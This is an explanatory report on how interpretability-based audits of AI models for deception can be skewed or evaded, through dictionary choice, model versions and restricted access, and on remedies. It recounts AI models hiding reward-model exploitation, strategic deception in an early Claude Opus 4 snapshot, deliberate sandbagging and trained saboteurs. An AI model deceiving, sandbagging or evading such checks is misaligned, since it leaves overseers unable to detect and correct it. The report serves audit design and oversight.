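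Width and sparsity also affect whether a feature is active when it should be. A dictionary may have a general feature for words that begin with L and a specific one for "lion". Since the "lion" feature already implies the first letter, and training penalizes or limits the number of active features, the general feature may stay inactive on "lion". David Chanin and colleagues call this absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). In Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, they found more absorption in wider and sparser dictionaries. They also found that a feature can split. For the letter L, a classifier using two features did much better than one using the best single feature, which suggests that the dictionary had divided the concept between them. For N, a second feature made hardly any difference.

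A feature labelled "deceiving the user" could fail in the same way. A narrower feature for lies about test results might absorb those cases, leaving the general feature inactive when the model tells one. A reviewer who checked only the general feature would conclude that the model was honest.

Sparsity can considerably change a dictionary's stability. For TopK dictionaries on GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of stable features fell from 62% to 50% as the number of active features rose from 32 to 80, while reconstruction improved. In an older design with about 62 active features, 81% of features were stable, but the dictionary explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a comparable TopK dictionary. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) reports a far sharper drop on Pythia 70M. The share of all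 features that were stable across three seeds was 64% with 64 active features, 56% with 128 and 3% with 256. At 256, most features had almost stopped activating, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable.

The amount of training text affects some measures of a dictionary's quality much more than others. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference. Training on activations chosen to be as different from one another as possible, instead of at random, raised automatic interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons but generally made reconstruction worse.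 A developer that wants to show reviewers well-labelled features could choose its training data this way without doing anything unusual.

The effect of the layer is less regular. Paulo and Belrose found similar overlap between seeds across the middle layers of Pythia, and less overlap in the early layers and the last layer. Gerasimov and colleagues reported that instability generally fell with depth in GPT-2 and Gemma 2. Even a stable dictionary is of little use if the relevant computation happens in a different layer.

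### Good descriptions of a random network

A developer might respond to these doubts by citing its dictionary's interpretability scores, which typically measure how well a language model's description of a feature predicts the feature's activity on new passages.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, gave Pythia models of many sizes random weights, trained sparse autoencoders on their activations and computed automated interpretability scores for the features. In many settings, the scores and the reconstruction quality were similar to those for the trained models. This may be because even a random network passes on information about the words it receives, and a feature that responds to a particular word is easy to describe.

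Stability across seeds distinguished trained from randomly initialized models better than description scores did. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a randomly initialized GPT-2, the features could still get high description scores, but the share that were stable fell sharply. Heap and colleagues recommend running a randomized baseline routinely. A reviewer could ask the developer to apply its dictionary pipeline to a randomized copy of the model and report the scores for both versions. If the scores are close, she has learned very little from the original model's score.

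### Many circuits for one behaviour

Circuits have a similar problem. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

One common approach is to find a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret it. The researchers found that many parts reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and that a single part could have several valid interpretations. Another approach is to start with an algorithm and search for neurons that correspond to its intermediate steps. The researchers tested this correspondence by changing a step in the algorithm, making the matching change in the network and comparing the outputs. They tried two algorithms and found perfect matches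 for each in several places in the network.

Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict or control the behaviour. That is reasonable for many engineering purposes, but some safety claims are about the reason for a behaviour. A developer might present a circuit in which a model refuses a request because it detects harm. If an equally good circuit attributes the refusal to detecting a test, the choice between them matters because they predict different behaviour outside tests.

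Researchers often support a circuit with a faithfulness score, which measures how much of the model's behaviour remains when they disable everything outside the circuit. Joseph Miller and colleagues, in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), list six choices that go into such a score:

- the size of the parts (for example whole attention heads or single features)
- whether to disable the parts themselves or the connections between them
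- what to put in place of the original activity (zero, an average, noise or activity from another input)
- which token positions to change
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a damaged one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on the rest of the model.

Their example options would make 384 combinations, though not all are sensible. No two of the earlier studies they compared made all the same choices. A statement that a circuit accounts for 90% of a behaviour therefore means little unless the method is also given, and a developer could try several methods before settling on a figure. Mahale's 15,840 combinations of settings for a single GPT-2 task suggest how large the range of choices can be.

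### Sixty dictionaries

Suppose a model sometimes deceives its users, and its developer tries 5 layers, 4 widths and 3 seeds, which makes 60 dictionaries. Each has a 5% chance of showing no active deception feature on the test conversations anyway. If the 60 results are independent, the chance that at least one dictionary wrongly clears the model is

$$1-0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$$

On average, three of the 60 will do so. The developer can give one of them to a reviewer, who can rerun the analysis and get the same result.

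Real dictionaries are not independent, because all 60 come from the same model and the developer probably uses the same conversations and labelling program for each. Neighbouring layers carry similar information, and dictionaries that differ only in the seed still share many features. If one of them misses a deception feature, the others are more likely to miss it too. If the three seeds always agreed, there would be only 20 separate results, and the chance of a wrong clearance would be 64%. If the widths always agreed as well, the chance would be 23%, and if all 60 dictionaries always agreed, it would be 5%. The reviewer usually doesn't know where in this range the true figure lies.

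The Bonferroni correction, a standard statistical method, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of attempts, and it works regardless of how the results depend on one another. To keep the overall risk at 5%, each of the 60 dictionaries would have to pass a test that wrongly clears the model only 0.083% of the time. But the reviewer can apply the correction only if she knows there were 60 attempts.

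A review can wrongly clear a model because the test conversations happened to contain very little deception. New conversations would probably reveal that error, but they would not help if the dictionary has no deception feature. When a developer can choose among dictionaries, the one that is worst at detecting deception gives the result most favourable to the developer, which is one more reason to test each dictionary on known deceptions.

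The same arithmetic can work against an honest developer. If each of 60 independent dictionaries has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there will probably be at least one. A reviewer with all 60 results should investigate a single alarm, but not treat it as enough to refute the developer's claim.

### What more layers, data and computing power add

Reviewers who use probes also depend on the developer's choice of layers. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much an auditor gains from seeing more layers, and whether data or computing power can make up for layers the developer withholds.

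Their simulated auditor is a small neural network used as a probe. They varied which parts of the model it could see, how many queries or transcripts it received, and how many parameters it had, which represented computing power. They ran every combination 64 times with different seeds. At the lowest level of access, the auditor saw only the model's answer. The next level added the score or probabilities behind the answer, and later levels added hidden layers one by one, from the layer nearest the output towards the input. In two of the three tasks, the audited models were tiny classifiers with five inputs, hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units, and one output.

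| Task | Audited models | Helped most | Helped little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | 1,650 tiny classifiers | More queries, larger probe | More layers |
| Detecting manipulated answers | 1,500 tiny classifiers | More layers, including the one nearest the input | Larger probe |
| Detecting lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | The layer nearest the output | Further layers, larger probe |

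The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Increasing queries from 4 to 100 reduced the error in estimating this gap by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough outputs.

In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input, one that produced the opposite answer with similar confidence. The researchers scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With only the answer, the probe scored about 0.50 no matter how much data or computing power it had. On average, the score behind the answer added 0.08, the hidden layer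 nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably retains information about the real input that the later layers have lost. Data beyond about 100 queries per model added little.

For lie detection, the researchers used transcripts from four open models, including Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. In the training examples, a system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the probe's score on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. With Mistral's model, however, further layers kept improving the score, and extra data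 could compensate for missing layers.

The type of lie mattered much more than the additional layers. With all the data and all the layers, the probes averaged 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on others. In one setting, where models gave a different answer under pressure than in neutral conditions, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. More training data often made performance on new types of lies slightly worse, plausibly because the probes became too specialized. A developer could truthfully report 0.99 and leave a reviewer with far too much confidence in its lie detector. To avoid this, the reviewer should choose which types of lies to test and keep them from the developer until the probe is final.

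Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules for audits should specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose. Their figures are less useful as general thresholds, because two of the tasks use synthetic data and very small models, the third uses a benchmark, and none involves a dictionary of features. Some charts show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, which makes the probes look better than they usually are, but the researchers disclose this and also plot averages. The results still make it hard to defend any fixed rule about which layers auditors can access. Access to only the layer nearest the output would be nearly enough to detect lies in most of these language models, but it would leave out information that helped to expose substituted answers in the classifiers.

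### Deliberate deception

A developer can mislead reviewers by choosing which genuine results to show, but a dishonest one could also rig the evidence. Since about 2019, researchers have used the word "fairwashing" for making an unfair model look fair with misleading explanations or evidence. That year, Kazuto Fukuchi and colleagues showed how a company could publish a biased sample of its decisions that looked fair and representative. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated on real data but not on the artificial inputs used by two popular explanation tools, so the tools did not reveal the discrimination.

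Robert Geirhos and colleagues later did something similar with feature visualizations, which are images generated to show what a unit in a vision network responds to. They altered networks so that the images showed patterns unrelated to how the units behaved on ordinary photographs. These were all laboratory demonstrations that required someone to tamper with the model or the evidence, whereas a developer can choose a favourable dictionary without tampering with either.

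### Disclosure, advance commitment and a second dictionary

The simplest remedy is for the developer to disclose every configuration it tried. For each dictionary, it should list the layer, width, sparsity, design, training text, amount of data, seed and result of the test in question. It should also identify the checkpoint that supplied the activations, since a dictionary may fit a later checkpoint less well. A reviewer who learns that 57 of 60 dictionaries showed an active deception feature will draw a different conclusion from one who sees only a dictionary that did not. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, also recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction quality. Disclosure takes the developer little extra work if it has already trained the dictionaries, but the reviewer has to trust that the list is complete.

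The developer can reduce that dependence by preregistering the analysis. Before anyone runs the test conversations, it writes down the configuration, how it will label the features, and the activation level above which a feature counts as active. It can still explore freely on other conversations, because the reviewer counts only the result of the preregistered analysis. The seed can come from a public random source. Even so, the dictionary the developer chooses may lack the relevant feature.

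A second dictionary can reveal such a gap. If the developer already has 60, the reviewer can pick one at random instead of training a new one. If the model passes review with only three of the 60, she has a 95% chance of picking one with which it does not pass. Training a new dictionary is more useful when the existing ones may share a weakness, for instance because the developer trained them all on text with very little deception.

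One new dictionary may not be enough. If a feature appears in any given dictionary with probability $q$, then $m$ dictionaries with different seeds all miss it with probability $(1-q)^m$. A 95% chance of finding the feature requires nine dictionaries when $q=0.3$ and 59 when $q=0.05$. Two or three will therefore find nearly all stable features but may miss many unstable ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary from the features that reappeared most often across several runs. It was more stable than an ordinary dictionary and reconstructed the activations almost as well. This is a good basis for describing a model in general, but a reviewer searching for rare deception should also examine the discarded features.

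The computing cost depends mostly on the size of the model and the width of the dictionary. Let $N$ be the number of parameters the model uses per token up to the chosen layer, $d$ the number of activations at that layer, $F$ the number of features and $T$ the number of training tokens. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter and token. The autoencoder has about $2dF$ weights, and training it takes about six operations per weight and token. The total is roughly

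$$C \approx (2N + 12\,dF)\,T$$

For a hypothetical model with $N$ = 100 billion and $d$ = 10,000, training a dictionary of one million features on a billion tokens would take about $3.2\times10^{20}$ operations. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would need about 220 hours, and eight such chips a little over a day. A dictionary of 34 million features, like Anthropic's largest for Claude 3 Sonnet, would need about 3,000 chip-hours for the same number of tokens, and probably more tokens. At three dollars per chip-hour, the smaller dictionary would cost about $700 and the larger about $9,000. These rough estimates leave out failed runs, storage and the researchers' time, which would probably cost more than the chips. The reviewer doesn't need a copy of the weights, because the training can run on the developer's systems.

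Training the dictionary on much less text would save compute but make a check on a deception feature less reliable. Such a check depends on individual features, and Ghosh and colleagues found that a dictionary can reconstruct activations accurately long before its individual features become reproducible.

A reviewer who gets only one dictionary can still look for features that are likely to be unstable. Lim and colleagues predicted stability from six statistics of a single training run, such as how often a feature is active and how close its direction is to those of its nearest neighbours. Given a random stable feature and a random unstable one, their classifier ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, features in crowded parts of the dictionary were more likely to reappear than isolated ones. The classifier also worked on larger Pythia models,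 but on GPT-2 it did worse than chance until they rescaled the statistics for that model. They tested no model with more than 410 million parameters, so a reviewer of a frontier model could at most use the method to choose which features to check first.

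## When the developer picks the model version

A reviewer with all 60 dictionaries can still examine a model that the developer never releases. Training often continues during a review, so she may get a checkpoint from weeks before the release. The developer may then fine-tune the model (train it further on a narrower set of examples) and release the result under the same name.

Two systems with identical weights can also differ. Many developers put a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before every conversation. The model processes these instructions as text, so they affect its activations on everything that follows. A safeguard such as a separate classifier can block an answer without changing the model's activations. Charnock and colleagues point out that safeguards can hide a model's capabilities, which is a reason to test without them. Switching off a classifier doesn't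 change the weights, but a "helpful-only" version was trained differently, so a deception feature that stays inactive in that version could be active in the release.

Some models never reach a reviewer because the developer uses them only internally. Outside investigators have already come across one such model that they could not query. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that audits should cover internal use, since a model can cause harm without being released.

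### An old dictionary on a new checkpoint

Suppose the developer trains a dictionary on checkpoint A and then continues training the model until checkpoint B. The reviewer runs the same conversation through both checkpoints. A computes the activations $x$, and B computes $x+\delta$.

The dictionary compares the activations with the same pattern $w_i$ for each feature $i$, so the feature's raw score changes by $w_i\cdot\delta$. If that change is close to zero, the feature behaves as before. Otherwise it may start or stop activating on some text. The dictionary then rebuilds the activations from its old directions, and any part of $\delta$ they can't express becomes reconstruction error. The dictionary has no feature for a concept that B has learned and A lacked, so the concept adds to the error or activates old features whose labels describe something else. In the invented claim, the deception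 feature might therefore be inactive only because the dictionary is out of date.

How much the choice of version matters depends on how much the model has changed between versions. In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries on base models, which have only learned to continue text, and applied those dictionaries to the chat models that developers had made from the base models. They replaced one layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and measured how much of the model's ability to predict the next token remained.

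| Chat model | Dictionary trained on | Prediction preserved | Variance explained | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Chat model | 99.0% | 69% | 101 |
| Mistral 7B | Base model | 98.9% | 61% | 126 |
| Gemma v1 2B | Chat model | 99.4% | 79% | 60 |
| Gemma v1 2B | Base model | 25% | Below zero | 219 |

The old dictionary worked almost as well as the new one for Mistral but failed for Gemma, where its reconstruction was worse than guessing the average activations. The researchers found unusually large differences between the weights of the two Gemma versions. A reviewer who knew only that one version was "base" and the other "chat" couldn't have distinguished the two cases.

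These figures exclude the fewer than 1% of tokens with extremely large activations, mostly start-of-text markers and line breaks. With those tokens included, Mistral's old dictionary explained only 32% of the variance. Training it on another 5 million tokens raised this to 65%, close to the result of a new dictionary trained on 800 million. Kissane and colleagues did not check whether the updated features were as easy to interpret.

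Later work suggests that this check is necessary. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained two small models for five rounds, each time on text generated by the previous version. They compared each version with a control given the same amount of training on real text. The original dictionary became steadily worse relative to the control. In Gemma 2 2B, the early layer hardly changed and the late layer changed most. Updating the dictionary restored most of the reconstruction quality, but in Pythia 160M the best single feature for a concept remained less informative than in the control. A probe using all the features did about as well as before, so the information remained but was spread over more features.

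A simplified linear dictionary shows how this can happen. Let the columns of $W$ be perpendicular feature directions of length one. The dictionary reconstructs activations $x$ as $WW^\top x$. If an update rotates the features among themselves, the new directions are $WQ$, where $Q$ is a rotation, and

$$(WQ)(WQ)^\top = WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top$$

The reconstruction is identical, but a concept that had one feature may now need several. Similarly, a traveller can still find every place on a map with a rotated grid, but a road that followed one grid line now crosses many.

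Gupte and colleagues measured how much more damage results from training a model only on its own output than from ordinary training. Developers don't normally train models that way, and the figures cover only the extra damage, so they don't indicate how quickly a dictionary becomes outdated during a normal training run. They do indicate that a developer can't show that an updated dictionary is sound by reporting its reconstruction error.

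Features can also stay in the dictionary but take on a different role. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) studied six pairs of base and chat models. On chat text, dictionaries from the base models reconstructed the chat models' activations only 7% to 8% worse. But on tokens where the two versions had clearly different activations, between 10% and 50% of the features active in either version were active in both.

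In one pair of base and chat models, the researchers picked the 64 features in each model that responded most to harmful requests. Only five features were on both lists. When they built a direction from the chat model's 64 features and removed it from the activations, the share of safe answers to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10%. With the base model's features, it fell only to about 70%. A reviewer who relied on labels from the earlier version would therefore have missed most of the features involved in refusing. She should have the labels rechecked on text that the new version has processed.

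Interpretability tools built for one version of a model can be harder to apply to earlier versions. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a dictionary trained on the final checkpoint's output weights failed on early checkpoints of Pythia 160M. A single dictionary trained across checkpoints could describe early and late ones with the same numbered features, but it needed extra parameters for each checkpoint.

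### Probes on successor models

Probes seem to survive changes better. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones with similar wording, such as questions about killing a person and killing a Python process. He then applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each model, the developer's chat version and one trained on a stronger model's written reasoning.

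The direction from harmless to harmful requests had turned by 17° to 35°, but AUROC on the main test prompts changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. A probe gives each request a score $w\cdot x+b$, so changes in the activations perpendicular to $w$ don't affect the score. A 30° turn alone would preserve $\cos 30^\circ$, or 87%, of the separation between the two groups. The probes on the second kind of successor kept 88% to 98% of it.

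If every score rose by the same amount, AUROC would stay the same, but more scores would cross a fixed alarm threshold. A claim that nothing rose "above this level" therefore needs a new threshold for the new version. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but alarming prompts in a separate collection, so a probe that transfers faithfully can keep making the same mistakes.

Other kinds of probe may be less durable. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly. One kind still had an AUROC of about 0.75 on the final checkpoint, but another kind's AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints. Neither study tested deception, and a probe trained on A may not detect a way of deceiving users that the model learned later.

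### Comparing two versions directly

If the reviewer can run both versions, she can look for the differences themselves, which researchers call model diffing. One tool for this is the crosscoder, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024. It learns one dictionary for both models, with a shared strength $f_j$ for each feature but a separate direction in each model:

$$x^A\approx b^A+\sum_j f_j\,d^A_j \qquad x^B\approx b^B+\sum_j f_j\,d^B_j$$

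If the direction $d^A_j$ has almost no length and $d^B_j$ is long, feature $j$ appears to exist only in B.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that features that appear new in the later model often are not. The original crosscoder design penalizes long directions, which can shrink the older model's direction for a concept to zero even when that model uses the concept. It can also represent a shared concept as two features, one for each model. Using this design, they found 3,176 features that appeared new in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, but most failed their test for being specific to that version. A design that limits the number of active features instead of penalizing length mostly avoided the problem. With it, they found features for false statements by users and for several reasons to refuse a request.

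Even the better crosscoder accounted for only 59% of the difference between the two models' predictions over full responses. Minder and colleagues also can't tell a new feature from an old one that now activates in different situations, which is the kind of change that Galichin and colleagues found. So when a developer reports that a crosscoder found no new deception feature, an old feature may still have taken on that role.

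The method is improving. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reserves part of the dictionary for differences between the models. It found relevant features in all ten narrowly fine-tuned models, compared with six for the best earlier method tested. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the comparison to models with different designs, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 100 million pairs of activations. All of these comparisons need activations from both models on matching text, so a reviewer can't make them if the developer withdraws the old checkpoint when it provides the new one.

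### Outside tests of early snapshots

In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described tests by Apollo Research, an organization that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. Apollo received an early snapshot of the model and found more strategic deception in it than in any frontier model it had studied before. It advised Anthropic not to deploy that snapshot, even internally. Anthropic said that much of the behaviour occurred because the snapshot readily followed harmful instructions in its system prompt, and that it had since largely fixed this fault. Anthropic also said its own similar tests made it confident that the later model was safer.

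That explanation is plausible, and it would have been unfair to judge the released model by a fault that Anthropic had fixed. But Apollo's warning applied to the earlier version, and the evidence that the fault was gone came from Anthropic. Apollo could have checked the fix by running the same tests on the release candidate, the version Anthropic intended to release.

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, lists outside tests by Apollo, the UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs. Apollo received an early checkpoint and a second one shortly afterwards. It saw no egregious misbehaviour, but declined to give a formal assessment because the model so often remarked that it might be in a test. Anthropic cautions against treating this as evidence for or against the model's alignment. A newer checkpoint did not help, because Apollo would have needed to develop new experiments.

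Anthropic's own staff could choose from more model versions. To look for deliberate underperformance in tests of dangerous capabilities, they randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from a mixture that included two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a helpful-only version, according to the system card as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. An outside reviewer with access to the same versions could use the same method.

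### What a fingerprint proves

The developer can record which version the reviewer has by giving her a cryptographic hash of the weights file at the start. The hash doesn't reveal the weights. When the developer releases the model, it computes the hash again, ideally with the reviewer or secure hardware checking the process. If the two hashes match, the files are identical for all practical purposes.

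A matching fingerprint does not show that the reviewer's queries went to that file, or that the public service uses it. To check, the reviewer can record the model's activations on a few hundred secret prompts during the review and repeat the measurement on the system that serves the public. Small numerical differences between machines are normal, so both sides should agree on a tolerance beforehand. The developer should also hash the system prompt, the classifiers and the other settings, because the fingerprint of the weights doesn't cover them.

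If the codes differ, the reviewer knows that something changed but not how much. Even storing the same weights at lower precision to save memory produces a different code. The two versions should therefore be compared before anyone concludes that the developer swapped the model.

Fingerprints are also useful for earlier checkpoints. The developer can list every saved checkpoint and its hash in the inventory, and the reviewer can choose which to test. She could easily miss a rare problem by testing a few at random, so she will usually do better testing those before and after each stage of training. If a deception feature is absent at the start and present at the end of a run with 200 checkpoints, she can test the middle one, then the middle of the half in which the change occurred, and so on. Eight tests are enough to find where the feature first appeared, if it appeared once and stayed.

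### When a review expires

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that findings include the conditions under which they are valid and lapse automatically when an important condition no longer holds. Major changes would trigger a new review, and automated monitoring would check for smaller changes.

For an interpretability review, the conditions could depend on the type of change:

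| Change after the review | Minimum before the finding applies again |
|---|---|
| New system prompt, same weights | Rerun the conversations with the new prompt |
| Safeguard added or removed | Retest the whole system; findings about the model alone can stand |
| Further fine-tuning | Check reconstruction layer by layer, retest known deceptions, recheck labels and thresholds, then rerun the main analysis |
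| New base model | Carry out a new review |

Version numbers are a poor trigger for a new review because a small increase can come with a large change in capability. In UK AI Security Institute tests reported in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.4 solved an average of 52.4% of expert-level cyber tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 71.4%. The amount of training is also an unreliable trigger, because brief fine-tuning can be enough to plant a specific behaviour. It's safer to run the quick checks after any change to the weights, and to require a full review if the model fails them.

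Developers can reasonably object that models change until release and that some late changes fix safety problems. If every fix restarted a full review, a developer would have a reason to leave a known fault alone. But the reviewer can do most of her work on an early checkpoint. She can learn how the dictionary behaves, choose the conversations and write the tests there, then rerun everything on the release candidate. The developer only has to keep the candidate unchanged during the rerun. If an urgent fix comes later, the developer can release the fixed model immediately and state that the review covers only the previous version until the reviewer has repeated her checks.

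## Fixed questions and open-ended querying

A reviewer who has the release candidate and a dictionary trained on it may still be limited to questions she and the developer agreed on in advance. With a fixed list, both sides know what the work will cost, another reviewer can repeat it, and nobody can change the criteria after seeing the results. But someone has to think of every question before looking at the model. In open-ended querying, the reviewer can instead run new inputs and analyses without asking the developer to approve each one.

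### Two reviews of one claim

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a model that illustrates the difference. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on invented documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. These included a preference for answers that recommend films or give a country's population in brackets. Further training taught the model to exploit the biases and hide that it did so. In one conversation, a user asked why an explanation of photosynthesis had ended by recommending two documentaries. Before the concealment training, the model answered that reward models prefer such endings. Afterwards, it answered that the documentaries were valuable suggestions for anyone interested in the subject.

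Suppose a company offers this model for review and claims that the model has no active feature for deceiving its user. For the fixed review, the company and the reviewer agree on 30 features with labels such as "deception" and "secrecy", 200 conversations, and an activation level. The claim passes if the reviewer finds that none of the 30 features exceeds that level in those conversations.

A reviewer with open-ended access could start from the documentaries, ask for recipes and tax advice, notice that film recommendations turn up there too, and look for features that these answers have in common. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues ran a similar search. They added up each feature's activation on the token that introduces the assistant's reply, across all the prompts in one of their training sets, and examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One was also active where the model quoted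 populations, wrote needless decimals, recommended films or urged people to vote. In the original Llama, the same feature responds mainly to technical text such as chemistry terms, and sometimes to text about machine learning.

Nobody compiling a list of deception features would include one that looks like chemistry, and a random sample of the dictionary would probably miss it too. Once the reviewer has noticed it, she can write prompts designed to elicit each habit and check whether the feature activates. She can also train a probe on answers with and without the habits, and suppress the feature to see whether the film recommendations stop, which would indicate whether it contributes to the behaviour or only accompanies it. Even then she might not work out why the model has these habits. The researchers say they don't know whether the feature would have led a team of auditors to the hidden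 objective.

### Anthropic's 2025 auditing game

The model is a copy of one that Anthropic's Samuel Marks and colleagues described in March 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They used the original in an auditing game, in which one team trains a fault into a model and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. Both models have the hidden objective of pleasing reward models by exploiting their biases.

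Three of the four teams found the objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, reports that teams could use behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. It says that success depended heavily on access to samples of that data, and that the team without access failed. Only one team in the game lacked the data, so its failure might instead be due to skill or luck.

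According to Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, the sparse autoencoder in the original game had been trained on the invented documents. A reviewer with a standard sparse autoencoder would have had a harder task, although the replication found its telling feature with a standard one.

Some unusual prompts also occasionally revealed the secret. When Marks's team had the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's, 1.2% of the samples revealed something about the biases. When they had it complete a text about an assistant's strange behaviour, 11.4% did. A reviewer would need about 250 attempts with the first prompt, or 25 with the second, for a 95% chance of at least one revealing sample. If an agreed list had allowed only one attempt at each, the reviewer would probably have found nothing. In the replication, both methods failed almost completely.

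An AI agent later attempted the same game in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). It had chat, data analysis and interpretability tools, but it won only 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the win rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to winning. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agent, so these rates may overstate its ability.

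### When white-box tools did not help

Later experiments were less favourable to white-box tools. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. An AI investigator questioned each model, then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Who chose the inputs | Success rate |
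|---|---|---|
| None | The investigator | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | The helper, with hints from the investigator | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with a helper model | The helper, with hints from the investigator | 53.2% |
| Ready-made transcripts | An automated tester with standard instructions | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | The investigator | 22.3% |

The best tools needed no access to the model's internals. They generated many varied prompts, which the investigator rarely did on its own. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models to audit, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on models with stronger concealment training.

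The design limited some of these tools. The researchers ran the sparse autoencoder on 50 generic prompts, so the investigator could not use it on a conversation it found suspicious. The autoencoder still helped in some cases. It raised the investigator's success at detecting one model's opposition to AI regulation from 1 of 16 runs with chat alone to 8 of 16, because features related to AI governance led the investigator to ask about particular laws. Two of the prompting tools did better, with 15 of 16.

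Investigators that read summaries of the ready-made transcripts questioned the model only about a third as often as those without summaries, and half of those with summaries used their questions to test ideas from the transcripts. Investigators with summaries recognized excessive deference to users more often (in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without summaries), but recognized a hidden concern for animal welfare less often (37 of 64, compared with 60). A human expert might be less influenced by the summaries than Claude Haiku 4.5, the small model that acted as the investigator. Still, a developer's package of evidence could plausibly narrow a reviewer's search even if she is free to go beyond it.

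Summaries can also obscure evidence in the transcripts. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), an automated tester produced about 2,100 conversations with each of five models, three of which Anthropic had trained to sabotage its work. The tester's summary reports and average scores exposed only one of the three. A human auditor then read some of the highest-scoring transcripts and classified all five models correctly within two hours. The task was fairly easy, since nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide their actions, but an auditor with only the reports would probably have cleared two of them.

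The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A team of reviewers received five models, two of which did worse on some tests than they could have. The other three had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that were meant to arouse suspicion. In the first phase, the reviewers had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, write prompts and use probes. They classified one of the five models correctly. According to *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, a LessWrong post on the results, the reviewers were more than 90% confident that each of the three harmless models was hiding its abilities. They described one of the two underperforming models as "the only model that should be deployed".

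A probe had correctly pointed to deception in one model, but the models' odd habits also set off false alarms, and the reviewers didn't know which readings to trust. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer brought out the hidden ability every time, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, and the reviewers judged two of the five models correctly. The rules of the first phase had excluded training, which turned out to be their most effective method. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes in its summary that the more promising methods need deeper access than outside evaluators often get.

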